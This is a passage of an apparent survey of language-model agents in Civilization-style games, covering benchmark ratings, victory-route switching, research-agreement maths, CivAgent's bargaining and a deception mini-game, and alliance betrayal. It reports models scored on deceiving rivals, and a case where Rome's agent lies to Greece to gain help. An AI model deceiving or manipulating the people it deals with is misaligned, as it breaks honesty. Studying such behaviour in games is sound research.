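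Chen and colleagues tested how the ratings settled as games accumulated. Qwen's Simple version started at about 1550, fell to 1450 after 20 games and ended up around 1425 after 50 to 60. Kimi's Simple version was unstable until about its fortieth game. Sonnet's Simple version settled near its final rating within 20 games, which is reassuring, but Qwen's rating kept falling after that point, so another 30 games would be useful. They conclude that their data can separate broad tiers of players. The overall ratings should not be used to make finer distinctions.

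The paper also rates agents separately by the type of victory they mainly pursued. Kimi's Briefed version gets 1612 in 17 games where it mainly pursued domination. MiniMax's Simple version gets 1713 in 15 games where it mainly pursued diplomacy, although the paper gives the same rating as about 1660 elsewhere. Both are well above VPAI, but they stand out among dozens of combinations of agent and victory type, so luck probably contributed. The agents also chose which victory to pursue. If Kimi aims for domination mainly when its neighbours are weak, its high rating in those games partly reflects their weakness.

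A better schedule could get more out of the same budget. Plomecka and colleagues schedule fewer matches between two models once they are more than 95 percent confident which is stronger, and focus on pairs that remain undecided. This saved about 62 percent of their matches. They can also replay a match with the same random seed and the sides swapped, so that neither model keeps the better starting position. In Civilization V, rotating eight players through all eight starting positions would take eight games per map, or about eight days of computing time. Chen and colleagues kept the seating order fixed and found no significant effect of seating in the games between VPAI players, but they recommend randomizing it in future.

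Even with a perfect schedule, a rating would still depend on the opponents and the harness. The rating "Kimi-K2.5, Briefed, 1503" applies to Kimi with GPT-OSS-120B as its briefer and VPAI as its general, among players from the spring of 2026. Chen and colleagues designed the benchmark so that a new agent can join after a few dozen games against part of the field. New agents could change the ranking of existing ones, for instance by overrunning those whose small armies had been enough against earlier opponents.

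## Choosing and changing the route to victory

To win, a player has to turn a strong position into one type of victory, and much of what it builds helps with some types more than others. An agent therefore has to choose a type early and later judge whether it is still the right choice.

### What the agent has to compare

Chen and colleagues define the four main victories of Civilization V in the instructions they give the model in *Vox Deorum*, and each victory requires a different estimate.

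| Victory | Condition | What the agent has to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Conquest (domination) | Control every original capital, or make its owner a vassal | Whether its army can beat the strongest rival and reach the most distant one |
| Science | Be the first to finish and launch a spaceship | How soon it and its rivals will have the technologies and parts |
| Culture | Build up enough tourism to outpace every other civilization's culture | How fast the most cultured rival is growing |
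| Diplomacy | Get enough delegates to become World Leader | How many votes it can collect |

Conquest and culture victories require success against every rival, so one strong holdout can block them. Each additional player is another potential holdout. A player pursuing a science victory can ignore a less advanced neighbour, as long as the neighbour doesn't attack.

The agent also has to compare its own finishing time with everyone else's. Suppose it is turn 250, the agent needs 100 more turns to win with its spaceship, and a neighbour is on course for a cultural victory on turn 320. Unless the agent can slow the neighbour down, it will lose by 30 turns if it carries on with science. If a diplomatic victory would take 60 turns from the moment of switching, the agent would win on turn 310 by switching at once. If it waited until turn 265 to switch, it would finish on turn 325, five turns after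 the neighbour.

Switching late also wastes more of what the agent has already built. Technology helps with every route, but a half-finished spaceship doesn't help an agent win votes for a diplomatic victory. Andrews and colleagues list placing districts, choosing a government and founding cities as commitments that a Civilization VI player can't undo. An agent that has filled its best sites with science districts can't move those districts if it later pursues culture.

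Sometimes the agent can keep its route and block the rival instead. A rival's tourism has to outpace the agent's culture, so building more culture could hold off the neighbour while the agent finishes its spaceship. This also takes time. *I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke* describes a game that ended with the bombing of Toulouse, in which the agent noticed French culture too late for any peaceful defence.

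Switching routes is worthwhile when a player's chance of winning on the new route, after allowing for lost time and wasted resources, is higher than its chance on the old one. A player with a 3 percent chance of winning has little to lose, so it should be willing to try almost anything. An agent that switches only when it is losing may therefore be right to switch then, but worse off than if it had switched 30 turns earlier.

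The Civilization VI tools do part of this comparison for the agent, since their victory progress report includes a rule-based assessment of which routes are viable. All three wins in that benchmark were science victories. The agents won none of the four games in which only a military victory counted, but those games also used a harder map, so the results are weak evidence of which route suits the agents best.

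### Conquest in the four-player games

A model can settle on a route early in the game. In the Polish game from *Vox Deorum*, the model was pursuing a cultural victory by turn 12, when Poland had one city and no tourism, and had met only one of its three rivals. Its reason was that Poland gets free policies at several points in the game. Poland also has two special military units and its own versions of the stable and the armory, which would have supported a case for conquest.

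Over the whole December 2025 study, the two models divided their time differently from VPAI and from each other. The table gives the differences from VPAI in percentage points, adjusted for the civilizations the players drew.

| | GPT-OSS-120B | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Time aiming for conquest | +44.2 | +11.5 |
| Time aiming for culture | −3.6 | +15.6 |
| Time aiming for science | −24.5 | −15.2 |
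| Time aiming for diplomacy | −16.2 | −11.9 |
| Victories by conquest | +31.5 | +7.1 (p = 0.232) |
| Victories by culture | −23.2 | −9.7 (p = 0.065) |

The differences without a p-value are all significant at p < 0.001. The last two rows must be shares of each player's wins rather than of all games, because GPT-OSS-120B won about as often as VPAI, and an average player wins only a quarter of four-player games.

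GPT-OSS-120B aimed for conquest far more than VPAI did, and a much larger share of its wins came that way. This difference in style had no detectable effect on how often it won. The maps may have made conquest easier, since a player needed only four capitals, including its own. Chen and colleagues warn that small maps may favour certain types of victory.

GLM-4.6 was more balanced, spending extra time on both conquest and culture. The extra time on culture didn't produce more cultural victories, which if anything made up a smaller share of its wins than of VPAI's. The target only influences what VPAI builds, so a civilization can win by a route it rarely targeted, or never achieve the victory it was targeting.

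### How often the models changed strategy

VPAI changed strategy 51.6 times per 100 turns, compared with 34.0 for GPT-OSS-120B and 13.9 for GLM-4.6. Chen and colleagues call this "stubbornness" and link it to occasional wishful thinking, such as adopting an aggressive strategy in a war the model was losing.

These counts probably include changes of economic and military strategy as well as of victory target, because VPAI's rate would produce almost 200 changes in a 375-turn game, and in the later Civilization V benchmark it changed its victory target only about 20 times a game. GLM-4.6's low figure therefore doesn't show that it stuck to one route to victory. GLM-4.6 also won about as often as VPAI with roughly a quarter as many changes, so the figure isn't evidence that changing less often does harm.

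The harness may encourage models to stick with a strategy. Every turn, the model rereads its own reasons for the current strategy and can leave everything unchanged with a single tool call. In the Polish game, the note from the previous decision described the plan as "executing perfectly", and the model repeated the phrase on turn 12, when there was hardly any evidence of whether the plan was working. The model's instructions, however, are to avoid wishful thinking and not to shy away from changing strategy. Nobody has tested how the models would behave without their old notes.

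### Favourite targets in the eight-player games

CivBench (Civ V), from April 2026, recorded which of the four victory types each agent was aiming for on every turn. Chen and colleagues found that agents divided their turns much less evenly than 25 percent for each type.

| Agent | Share of game time |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, Briefed | 77.6% science |
| Sonnet 4.5, Simple | 65.0% science |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Briefed | 51.7% diplomacy |
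| DeepSeek-V3.2, Briefed | 46.7% diplomacy |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, Simple | 27.4% diplomacy |
| MiniMax-M2.5, both versions | 35.6–41.8% culture, about 33% conquest |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most committed to its favourite target, exceeding VPAI by 17.3 to 21.5 percentage points. The Simple version's overall rating was about equal to VPAI's, so this commitment didn't necessarily make it weak. The Briefed version was even more committed and had a much lower rating, but the briefings could have caused both differences.

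GPT-OSS-120B favored diplomacy in the later games, which is surprising because it had favored conquest in the 2025 games. The later games had eight players instead of four, the model set the flavors directly, and the version that favored diplomacy read briefings. Any of these changes could have shifted its preference. Conquest is less attractive with seven rivals to defeat, and briefings alone seem to have changed DeepSeek's share for diplomacy by 19 points. GPT-OSS-120B's preference for conquest therefore applies only to a particular set-up.

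Within the benchmark, though, each model switched targets in a recognizable pattern. Chen and colleagues counted how often each agent moved from one target to another, for instance from culture to conquest. The average correlation between these patterns was 0.76 for the two versions of the same model and 0.07, or almost none, for different models.

### Changing course when already losing

Most models changed their victory target about two to six times a game, compared with about 19.6 times for VPAI. Chen and colleagues left out the first 25 turns, when indecision would have inflated the count.

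The agent mostly changed its route to victory when its estimated chance of winning was well below an equal share of 12.5 percent. The researchers had expected otherwise, and describe the models as reacting to trouble rather than anticipating it.

A figure below 12.5 percent is weaker evidence of this than it looks, because most players spend much of the game below that level. If one player has a 40 percent chance of winning, the other seven average less than 9 percent. Even an agent that changed targets at random would therefore usually do so when its chance was below 12.5 percent. VPAI is a better comparison. Most models changed course from worse positions than VPAI did, but most of them were also weaker players and probably spent more of the game in bad positions. A better test would compare an agent's chance of winning on the turns when it switched with its chance on other turns at the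 same stage of the game.

It is also unclear how much a recorded change alters the agent's play. The target had little effect by itself in the Null player's games, and the language models set their flavors separately. A model that changed its target from culture to science without adjusting its flavors might therefore keep building much the same things. A model could also shift gradually towards science without changing its target.

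### When the favourite route is not the best one

The Simple version of MiniMax-M2.5 chose culture more often than any other victory, and also switched to it most often. Yet its highest rating was for games in which it mainly pursued diplomacy. The benchmark paper gives two values for that rating, 1713 and 1659.7. If VPAI is also rated 1500 here, these would mean a 77 or 71 percent chance, respectively, of doing better than VPAI in the same game. Both values suggest that MiniMax was unusually good at diplomacy, though it seldom pursued it.

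But the rating comes from only 15 of the agent's 118 games. Like Kimi's rating for domination, it also depends on when the agent chose that target.

The tendency to switch targets when losing also biases the ratings. Suppose MiniMax aims for diplomacy in 30 games. In 15 it does well and keeps the target to the end. In the other 15 it falls behind early and spends most of the game on culture instead. Diplomacy's rating would then be based on the good games, while culture's would include many of the bad ones, even if MiniMax was no better at diplomacy. Any target that an agent tends to abandon as soon as it falls behind will look stronger than it is.

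Chen and colleagues see a similar mismatch in Sonnet 4.5's Simple version, which nearly always pursued science although it may have been better at another route. It played only 28 games, most of them for science, so there is very little evidence of how well it would do on any other route.

### Two copies in the same race

Sonnet's two versions always played in the same games and usually both pursued science. Only the first civilization to launch its spaceship wins, so two players pursuing science lower each other's chances even if they never fight.

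Suppose one such agent would finish its spaceship in time to win 30 percent of its games as the only scientific player, and an equally good copy then joins the game. If their successes are independent, both finish in time in 9 percent of games, and each comes second in half of those. Each agent's chance of winning falls from 30 percent to 25.5 percent, but the chance that one of the two wins rises to 51 percent, so choosing the same route can hurt each copy while helping the pair. If instead the same peaceful, slow games suit both of them, they will succeed in the same 30 percent of games and each will win only 15 percent.

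Agents that choose the same route could hinder each other more on routes other than science, where two civilizations don't slow each other's research. Two civilizations pursuing a cultural victory hinder each other because each one's tourism has to outpace the other's culture. Two agents seeking the World Leader's office compete for the same votes.

A player facing a mix of opponents can avoid a crowded race by checking which victories its rivals are pursuing. But two copies of one model are likely to reason alike, so if both conclude that science is too crowded, they may both move to culture. Heading straight for a single victory is also risky. Chen and colleagues point out that rivals can attack a player who does this, or join forces against an early leader.

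The benchmark had no games with a single Sonnet, so its results can't show how much the overlap hurt either version. The overlap also doesn't explain why the Briefed version rated so far below the Simple one, since both versions faced it. Replaying the same starts with VPAI in place of one Sonnet would measure the effect.

### Stubbornness or useful persistence

Chen and colleagues leave open whether the models lack initiative and change course too late, or show a useful persistence that rule-based systems don't have. They also leave open whether the mismatch between preference and strength is a weakness or a natural response to competition.

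A player has good reason to stick with one route to victory, because long projects help only if they are finished, and a civilization that changes its aim every 20 turns may finish none. But VPAI changes its aim about that often and still matches the best language models, so frequent changes can't do much harm, at least in the way VPAI makes them. The evidence that the models are stubborn is that their chances of winning are already low when they switch, though as the example of the 3 percent player shows, switching from a hopeless position can be sensible. The existing records can't settle whether persisting or switching is better, because they don't show what would have happened if the same agent had made the other choice.

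Researchers could find out by replaying saved games, which Chen and colleagues suggest as future work. They would take a position from about 30 turns before an agent changed its target and continue it several times in each of three ways: with the agent free to choose, told to keep its target until the end, or told to switch at once to the target it later chose. In the last group, the agent would also have to adjust its flavors, research and policies to suit the new target. If switching early won more games than free choice, the agent had waited too long. If keeping the original target won more games than free choice, the agent should not have switched. Similar results in all three groups would suggest that the target matters little while VPAI handles the tactics.

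The experiment should also include positions from games in which the agent never switched. Otherwise it would cover only plans that the agent gave up, and miss those that succeeded because the agent kept to them.

*CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides a working model for this in Freeciv. It continues each saved game four times: twice unchanged, once with a real change such as extra gold, and once with a placebo, a change that should make little or no difference. Reloading a game can alter its random numbers, so the two unchanged continuations may differ, and the size of that difference shows how much of any effect could be luck. In the experiment on victory targets, a suitable placebo would be an instruction to review the current target without any pressure to change it.

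Li and colleagues also used saved positions from 36 worlds to compare an agent's original plan, its own revision and plans revised with advice from another model. They carried out each plan four times for 20 turns. Advice from GPT-5.6 Sol raised the final score by an estimated 1.40 points over the agent's own revision, and advice from Claude Opus 5 raised it by 1.28, while advice from Kimi K3 lowered it by 0.66. In one case, the agent had read a conditional risk of losing cities as a certainty. Opus corrected this and had it spend its remaining gold on one fortified defender, which saved two cities. An agent's own review can evidently miss better plans, which slightly supports the stubbornness reading. But the study did not test changes of victory target, and the score after 20 turns would be a poor measure of a cultural or diplomatic plan.

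Researchers testing victory targets would have to run each game to the end. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in wins from 10 to 20 percent, they would need about 200 runs in each group, for example four from each of 50 saved positions. Three groups would require about 600 partial games, compared with the benchmark's 307 full games with language models.

The same method could test MiniMax's apparent strength in diplomacy. Researchers would assign it culture in half of the runs from each position and diplomacy in the other half. If MiniMax still won much more often with diplomacy when it could not choose when to pursue it, then it would be losing games by favoring culture.

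## Trade, research agreements and other formal deals

A player can progress faster toward its chosen type of victory by making deals with rivals, such as swapping technologies or sharing the cost of research. The game carries out these formal deals once both sides accept, but it does not enforce promises made in conversation. A deal also helps the rival, so the player has to judge whether its own gain justifies that help.

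### Clauses, acceptance and duration

Each clause of a Freeciv treaty specifies a giver and an item. If Rome offers Egypt Bronze Working in exchange for Pottery and 50 gold, the treaty has three clauses. The players can add and remove clauses until both accept the whole list. According to the Freeciv Wiki, players need an embassy before they can trade gold, technologies or maps. They establish one by sending a diplomat into a foreign city.

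Civilization V has a trade screen with one side for each civilization. *Game Concepts*, a guide to the rules of Vox Populi, explains that a player puts items on both sides and proposes the trade, which takes effect as soon as the other civilization accepts. If the other civilization refuses, the player can ask what would make the deal work. The two sides don't have to be equal, and a player can give something away.

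Some deals, such as a payment of gold, finish at once, while others run for a fixed time. In Vox Populi, an open borders agreement, which lets units enter the other player's territory, lasts 20 turns. Resource trades last 30 turns and defensive pacts last 50.

War ends many of these arrangements early. It also closes the two civilizations' embassies, which they need for open borders, defensive pacts and research agreements. The Civilization Wiki notes that a public denunciation also closes embassies in Civilization V. A player who denounces a trading partner therefore has to reopen the embassy before signing most new treaties.

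### What a research agreement pays

Browd's *Research Agreements (BNW)*, a player's guide to Civilization V with its Brave New World expansion, gives the exact rule. Both civilizations need embassies, a declaration of friendship and the Education technology. Each pays between 250 and 400 gold, depending on the era, and after 30 turns each receives the same number of research points:

research points = m × min(a, b) ÷ 3

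Here a and b are the points that the two partners produced themselves during the 30 turns. The multiplier m is normally 0.5, and one wonder and one policy each add 0.25. Suppose one partner makes 200 points a turn and the other 100, for totals of 6,000 and 3,000. Each then receives 0.5 × 3,000 ÷ 3, or 500 points, which equals two and a half turns of research for the stronger partner and five for the weaker.

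The weaker partner's output determines how many points both sides get, so that partner can gain by building its universities before it signs. If it signs first and makes 50 points a turn for 15 turns, then 100 a turn for the next 15 once the universities are built, its total is 2,250 and each side gets 375 points. If it builds the universities before signing, each side gets 500.

Players don't have to stay friends for the agreement's full 30 turns, but if they go to war with each other, both lose their gold and receive nothing. The same happens if a third player eliminates one of them. Browd suggests that it can be worth protecting a partner who is about to be eliminated until the agreement finishes.

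Similar deals in the other games work differently:

| Game | What the players need | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Vox Populi | Education, embassies, friendship and gold from each side | Research after 30 turns, based on both partners' output; a player can't get more from the partner than it produced itself |
| Civilization VI, standard rules | Friendship or an alliance, and Scientific Theory on both sides | A boost towards one agreed technology |
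| Freeciv | An embassy | A complete technology, as soon as both accept the treaty |

In Civilization VI, a research agreement must cover a technology that neither player has researched or received a boost for (Moginheden, 2020, *Research agreements*). Its length depends on both players' research rates. If one player gets the boost or the technology some other way, the agreement ends and the other gets its boost immediately, according to Civilopedia's *Research Agreements*. The built-in AI pays for the agreement when it is ahead in technology and demands payment when it is behind.

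A civilization that sells a technology in Freeciv keeps the technology and gives up no research, but it loses its lead in that technology. The buyer may have to spend more of its research on upkeep. Under one set of Freeciv rules, described in the guide *Science Advances*, upkeep rises with the total research required for the technologies a civilization knows.

In their Unciv experiments, Wang and colleagues removed the technology requirement for research agreements, so agents could propose them from the first turn. Their paper doesn't give the agreements' price, duration or payoff.

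### When helping a rival is worth it

A player in the forum thread *Need some clarification on the Research Agreement* says research agreements have the "very significant cost of helping your opponents". How much that matters depends on how many opponents there are.

Whether a deal helps the partner that gains less from it can depend on the number of players. Suppose each player starts with a strength of 1, and a player's chance of winning equals its strength divided by everyone's total strength. Two players sign a deal that raises one to 1.1 and the other to 1.2. In an eight-player game, the total rises to 8.3, so the chance of the partner that gained less rises from 0.125 to 1.1 ÷ 8.3, or about 0.133. In a two-player game, the same deal lowers its chance from 0.5 to 1.1 ÷ 2.3, or about 0.478. With three players, its chance stays at exactly a third, or 1.1 ÷ 3.3.

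The general rule is simple. If a player with strength s gains g, its partner gains h, and the total strength was T, then

(s + g) ÷ (T + g + h) is greater than s ÷ T exactly when g ÷ (g + h) is greater than s ÷ T

A deal helps a player if the player's share of the joint gain is larger than its current chance of winning. In the example, the partner that gained less gets one third of the joint gain, so it should sign if its chance of winning is 0.125 and refuse if it is 0.5. A leader should therefore be more selective about deals than a mid-ranked player.

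Both partners in a Civilization V research agreement get the same number of points, so each gets half the joint gain. By this rule, and ignoring the gold it costs, the agreement benefits any player with less than a 50% chance of winning.

The illustration leaves out several factors. A small lead can be decisive in a race, so a civilization's chance of winning may not be proportional to its strength. A neighbour may use its new technology to build better soldiers and attack the partner that helped it, which is harder for a distant civilization. A partner pursuing science benefits more from research than one pursuing culture. A war could also cancel the agreement after the gold has been spent.

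Refusing a deal also has a downside, because the other players can make deals among themselves. If six of the eight players pair off and each rises to 1.1, the other two fall from 0.125 to about 0.116. If all eight pair off, everyone returns to 0.125.

### CivRealm's test of trading

Qi and colleagues describe only one type of diplomacy mini-game in CivRealm, called TradeTechs. The player negotiates with one other civilization and succeeds by obtaining at least one technology. The number and type of technologies each side starts with vary, and the skill level of the built-in AI sets the difficulty.

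The score counts the technologies a player receives but not what it gives up for them, so a player that gives away five technologies to get one still counts as successful. A better measure would compare what each side gained, since the trading partner is also a rival.

Qi and colleagues plot their reinforcement learning agent's learning curve on TradeTechs but give no success rate in the text. They report no results for a language model, although they consider the ability to negotiate in ordinary language one of its main advantages.

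### How CivAgent handles an offer

CivAgent, Wang and colleagues' Unciv agent, is the most detailed attempt to have language models make deals in these games. Every five turns, the model can use up to three of nine skills. Most are diplomatic, such as offering peace, proposing a research agreement or starting a trade negotiation. The others let it choose the next technology and the balance between military and economic production.

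To make a proposal, the model reasons about the state of the game, sets long-term and short-term goals, and picks a skill that serves them. Software checks that the choice is legal. The two sides can bargain in conversation before the recipient answers "agree" or "disagree" on its own turn.

Suppose Egypt proposes a research agreement to Rome. Rome's model first considers why Egypt would want one, then considers separately what would happen if Rome accepted and if it refused. Before deciding, the model reads the five most similar experiences from earlier play, which the harness finds by comparing their wording with the current situation.

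In some versions, a simulator loads the saved game and has Unciv's built-in AI play on for a chosen number of turns, once with the deal and once without it. It can simulate about ten turns a second. The harness adds the difference in each civilization's strength between the two runs to the model's prompt, so the model doesn't have to work out the trade's effect by itself.

The simulator holds diplomatic relations constant, which is a serious limitation for an agent that specialises in diplomacy. It can estimate how much a research agreement speeds up Rome's research, but it can't show Greece taking offence at the agreement and attacking. Its forecasts could also reflect armies that Rome has never seen. Wang and colleagues show each model only what its civilization could know, but the saved game contains the whole world, and they may not have hidden the rest from the simulator.

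### Fifty games between versions of CivAgent

Wang and colleagues ran 50 games in which four versions of CivAgent, all using GPT-3.5-turbo, played against each other as Rome, Greece, Egypt and the Aztecs.

| Version | Average score | Research agreements proposed per game | Research agreements accepted | Alliances accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivAgent-N (one basic prompt) | 17.6 | 11.9 | 72.7% | 32.4% |
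| CivAgent-W (step-by-step reasoning) | 18.2 | 22.5 | 72.7% | 44.8% |
| CivAgent-S | 24.9 | 16.1 | 73.3% | 48.3% |
| CivAgent-SR (simulator and reflection) | 39.2 | 17.3 | 76.5% | 60.0% |

The scores add up to about 100, so they are probably shares of the four players' total strength. If so, CivAgent-SR had much more than an equal share of 25, and CivAgent-S had almost exactly that.

The paper credits both the simulator and reflection (written lessons from earlier decisions) for the improvement. But it is inconsistent about whether CivAgent-S has the simulator. The name and the discussion of results imply that it does, but according to the list of versions, it doesn't. The comparison therefore can't show how much the simulator contributed by itself.

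Research agreements don't seem to explain the ranking either. The other players accepted them at nearly the same rate from every version, and CivAgent-W proposed the most but finished third. They did accept alliances at a higher rate from versions with higher scores. Wang and colleagues think this shows that the better versions judge the situation well and make sensible proposals. But the high scores could also be the cause, because a strong civilization is an attractive ally whether or not its proposals are sensible.

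### Haggling and lying

Two mini-games test bargaining and deception separately, using the same prompts as the full game. In the negotiation game, the buyer opens with a fixed offer, for example 20 gold for two luxury gems. Before the talks, the simulator finds the highest price the buyer can pay without ending up worse off. It might try 100 gold and check the buyer's civilization score 20 turns later. If the score is lower than it would have been without the trade, the simulator tries 50, then perhaps 75, until it finds the break-even price. It finds the seller's lowest acceptable price in the same way.

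Each side learns only an approximate market price, which can be up to 20 percent away from the true limit. They have four rounds to agree. The result is the buyer's share of the gap between the two sides' limits. If the buyer would pay up to 100 gold and the seller would accept as little as 40, a price of 55 gives the buyer 45 of the 60 gold in the gap, or 75 percent.

These limits are rough estimates of what a trade is worth. Gold affects the civilization score only through a bonus to military strength and through whatever the built-in AI buys with it during those 20 turns. Wang and colleagues also don't say how they score talks that fail, which matters because a stubborn bargainer gets good prices but loses some deals.

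In the deception game, one player writes a message to fool another about the state of the game. The other player has the same information and decides whether to believe the message. The deceiver wins if the other player believes it.

The published averages aren't quite comparable, since the models faced human experts and the experts didn't face each other. The experts' average as sellers also doesn't match the results it summarises. Averaging only the results against the five models gives these figures, in percent:

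| Player | Buyer's share when buying | Buyer's share when selling (lower is better) | Fooled the other player | Was fooled (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 67.4 | 30.7 | 80.9 | 33.0 |
| Llama3-8B | 54.5 | 52.8 | 65.2 | 64.3 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 51.6 | 53.2 | 64.9 | 60.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 45.1 | 62.2 | 76.4 | 99.9 |
| Gemma-7B | 35.3 | 55.0 | 66.1 | 95.9 |
| Human experts | 83.0 | 33.1 | 86.7 | 48.1 |

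GPT-4 was the best of the models at all four tasks. The experts were much better buyers than GPT-4, but about equal to it as sellers against the same opponents. When the experts bargained directly with GPT-4, they did better in both roles, getting 70.6 percent of the bargaining room as buyers and holding GPT-4 to 41.3 percent as sellers. All these models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how current models bargain.

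In Wang and colleagues' results, human experts fooled every model at least as often as GPT-4 did, which contradicts their statement that GPT-4 scored higher than humans as a deceiver. GPT-4 did better than the experts at spotting deception.

Even that result needs care, because every message in the game came from a player instructed to deceive, so a detector that labeled every message deceptive would get a perfect score. The published example of a deceptive message offers Egypt a research agreement and a cultural exchange in friendly terms, and it contains no obvious false statement. A player who rejected every message like that would also turn down good deals from honest partners. Adding sincere messages to the game would show whether GPT-4 can distinguish them from deceptive ones or just flags everything.

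### A false story in Greece's memory

In one full game, a lie about a research offer affects later decisions. Greece and Egypt are at war. Egypt offers Rome a research agreement, which Rome refuses because it suspects that Egypt wants to draw it into the war. Rome accepts an offer of friendship from Greece and then attacks the Aztecs. It also tells Greece that Egypt tried to recruit Rome for an attack on the Aztecs and that Rome refused, although Egypt had proposed only joint research. Greece believes the lie and gives Rome military and technological help, and the Aztecs soon fall.

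Rome's false claim that it turned down Egypt, Greece's enemy, changes the text given to Greece's model but not the map, armies or treaties. CivAgent's prompt includes recent dialogue along with facts from the game, and the harness summarises older dialogue instead of deleting it. The claim can therefore still be in the prompt when Greece later decides whether to help Rome, making Rome look like a loyal friend. A summary could make this worse by keeping the claim but omitting that it came from Rome.

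Greece could not directly check what Egypt and Rome had said to each other in private, but it could have noticed that Rome had something to gain from the story. A harness could make this easier by labelling each claim with its source and keeping claims separate from facts in the saved game.

Greece might have helped Rome even without the lie, since it had offered friendship before hearing it and was already fighting Egypt. Researchers could measure the lie's effect by replaying the turn many times from the same saved game, with the false message in half of the runs and a neutral one in the other half.

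Wang and colleagues also wanted people to play against CivAgent. Because Unciv has no chat, they connected the game to Discord, a messaging service, where players can talk to each civilization privately or in a group. The system can also ask players to rate the agents' decisions and how human they seem. The paper mentions an internal trial with a hundred players as evidence that researchers can collect such data cheaply. It gives no ratings, game results or conversations from the trial, so readers can't tell whether people trusted CivAgent, exploited it or found it a good partner.

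### How much diplomacy the model controls

The four games give the model very different ways to make a deal.

| Project | What the model does | What it leaves to other software |
|---|---|---|
| CivRealm (Freeciv) | Adds and removes clauses, accepts and cancels treaties | Replies from built-in AI players |
| CivAgent (Unciv) | Chooses proposals, bargains in its own words, answers offers | Checking that a proposal is legal |
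| CivBench (Civ VI) | Fills in the terms of a trade, accepts or rejects offers | All replies, which come from the built-in AI |
| Vox Deorum and CivBench (Civ V) | Sets attitudes towards other players | Choosing, proposing and answering every deal |

The tools for Civilization VI let the model offer or request gold, resources, diplomatic favor and open borders, and propose a joint war. The trade tool has no field for a message, so the model can't argue for its offer, and bargaining depends less on persuasion than on knowing what to ask for and remembering to ask. The model can also run the tool in a test mode, which shows the built-in AI's counter-offer without committing to anything. This helps it learn what terms the built-in AI would accept, which CivAgent's buyers and sellers have to guess about each other.

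Glama doesn't list research agreements among the items an agent can trade. An agent can instead form a research alliance if it has declared friendship with the other civilization and unlocked the Diplomatic Service civic, a step in the game's cultural development.

In the Civilization V projects, VPAI makes the deals, and the model can't control their timing. The model may predict that a research agreement would yield more after its universities are ready in ten turns, but it has no way to make VPAI wait.

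## Alliances, promises and betrayal

When two civilizations trade horses for gold, both receive their side of the deal immediately. An alliance takes more trust. Rome may send soldiers to help Egypt now, hoping that Egypt will help Rome forty turns later, but by then Egypt may have no reason to. The game enforces some terms, such as open borders, but it can't make Egypt send its army. And because most games have a single winner, two allies who defeat everyone else must then compete with each other.

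### When loyalty pays

Suppose the alliance saves Rome 2 points a turn, because Rome needs fewer soldiers on the Egyptian border. A surprise attack would gain Rome 20 points once and end the alliance for good. With 50 turns left, loyalty is worth 100 points, far more than the attack. In the last nine turns, loyalty is worth 18 points or less, so attacking gains Rome more.

Rome's reputation matters too. If three other civilizations have similar arrangements with Rome and would cancel them after a betrayal, Rome would lose 8 points a turn instead of 2 by attacking. Attacking would then be worthwhile only in the last two turns.

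If players know which turn is the last, an alliance weakens long before that turn. If Egypt expects Rome to attack with nine turns left, Egypt should attack with ten left, and Rome, expecting that, should attack with eleven left. Repeating this reasoning leaves no turn on which the alliance is safe. Real players seldom think so far ahead, and a Civilization game usually ends when somebody wins, on a turn nobody knows in advance. If the game has a fixed chance of ending after each turn, Rome does better in this example by staying loyal to Egypt as long as that chance is below 10 percent, even without the other three partners.

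A common enemy can hold allies together even if they don't trust each other. Suppose Persia is the strongest player, with an army of 150, and Rome and Egypt have 100 each, enough to stop Persia together. If Rome attacks Egypt and wins but loses 40, it has to face Persia alone with an army of 60. Once Persia's army has shrunk to 80, Rome no longer needs Egypt, and Egypt is now the bigger obstacle.

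Game theorists use the term "cheap talk" for promises that are free to make and not binding. O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperate to Compete*, point out that cheap talk can change what even perfectly rational players do, and that players who interact repeatedly learn who is reliable. This learning also limits deception. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which discusses AI players of the board game Diplomacy, includes the warning that a trick works only if used sparingly, because each use makes the other player less trusting.

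### Few Civilization games between models

Researchers have hardly tested alliances, promises and betrayal with current language models in Civilization-style games. In Civilization VI, the agents built by Andrews and colleagues can use a dedicated tool to form alliances, and their playbook includes advice to look for eligible partners every 20 turns. But every ally in these runs was a built-in AI player. The game's debugging port accepts only one connection, which limits games between several models.

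In the Scythian game, for example, Babylon's running total of diplomatic points was +12, with 6 points for a delegation, 3 for open borders and 3 because Babylon's leader likes civilizations with strong armies. The agent predicted in its diary that Babylon would probably declare friendship. The agent could try to raise the total, but it could not win Babylon over with a promise.

Andrews and colleagues don't report how many alliances their agents formed, how long these lasted or who ended them. They have released complete logs of the tool calls, so readers could at least count the attempts to form alliances. In *I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke*, the agent's alliances may have kept its borders peaceful, but they didn't stop France from winning.

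Several models play in the same game in the 2026 Civilization V benchmark, but they can't talk to each other and can influence diplomacy only through VPAI's settings. Li and colleagues' Freeciv worlds contain three to ten civilizations that form alliances and fight. Built-in players control all of these civilizations, and the language models only predict what will happen.

CivAgent is a partial exception, because its four players did bargain with each other. Wang and colleagues explain that Rome, in the game where it lied to Greece, accepted Greek friendship partly to keep Greece from interfering while Rome attacked the Aztecs. That is a plausible use of an alliance, but it is one case with an old model. The published acceptance rates don't show how many alliances held. No experiment published up to December 2026 seems to have had current models negotiate freely with each other in a full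 Civilization-style game.

### Seven powers and no binding promises

Most of the evidence on promises between models comes from Diplomacy rather than Civilization-style games. Seven players each control a European power, starting in 1901. They negotiate privately, and no agreement is binding. The map has 34 supply centers, and the first player to own 18 wins. Each power starts with three centers and three armies or fleets, except Russia, which has four of each.

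After negotiating, all players write their orders in secret and then reveal them together. A unit can hold its position, move, support another unit, or, if it is a fleet, carry an army across the sea. The game has no dice; every unit has a strength of 1, and each valid support adds 1.

These rules make other players' help very valuable. If a French army attacks a German army in Munich, the strengths are equal and the attack fails. If an Italian army next to Munich supports the attack, France has a strength of 2 against 1 and takes the city. Italy gains nothing that turn and has to trust France to return the favour. France also has to trust Italy, because if Italy secretly orders its army elsewhere, France finds out only when the attack fails.

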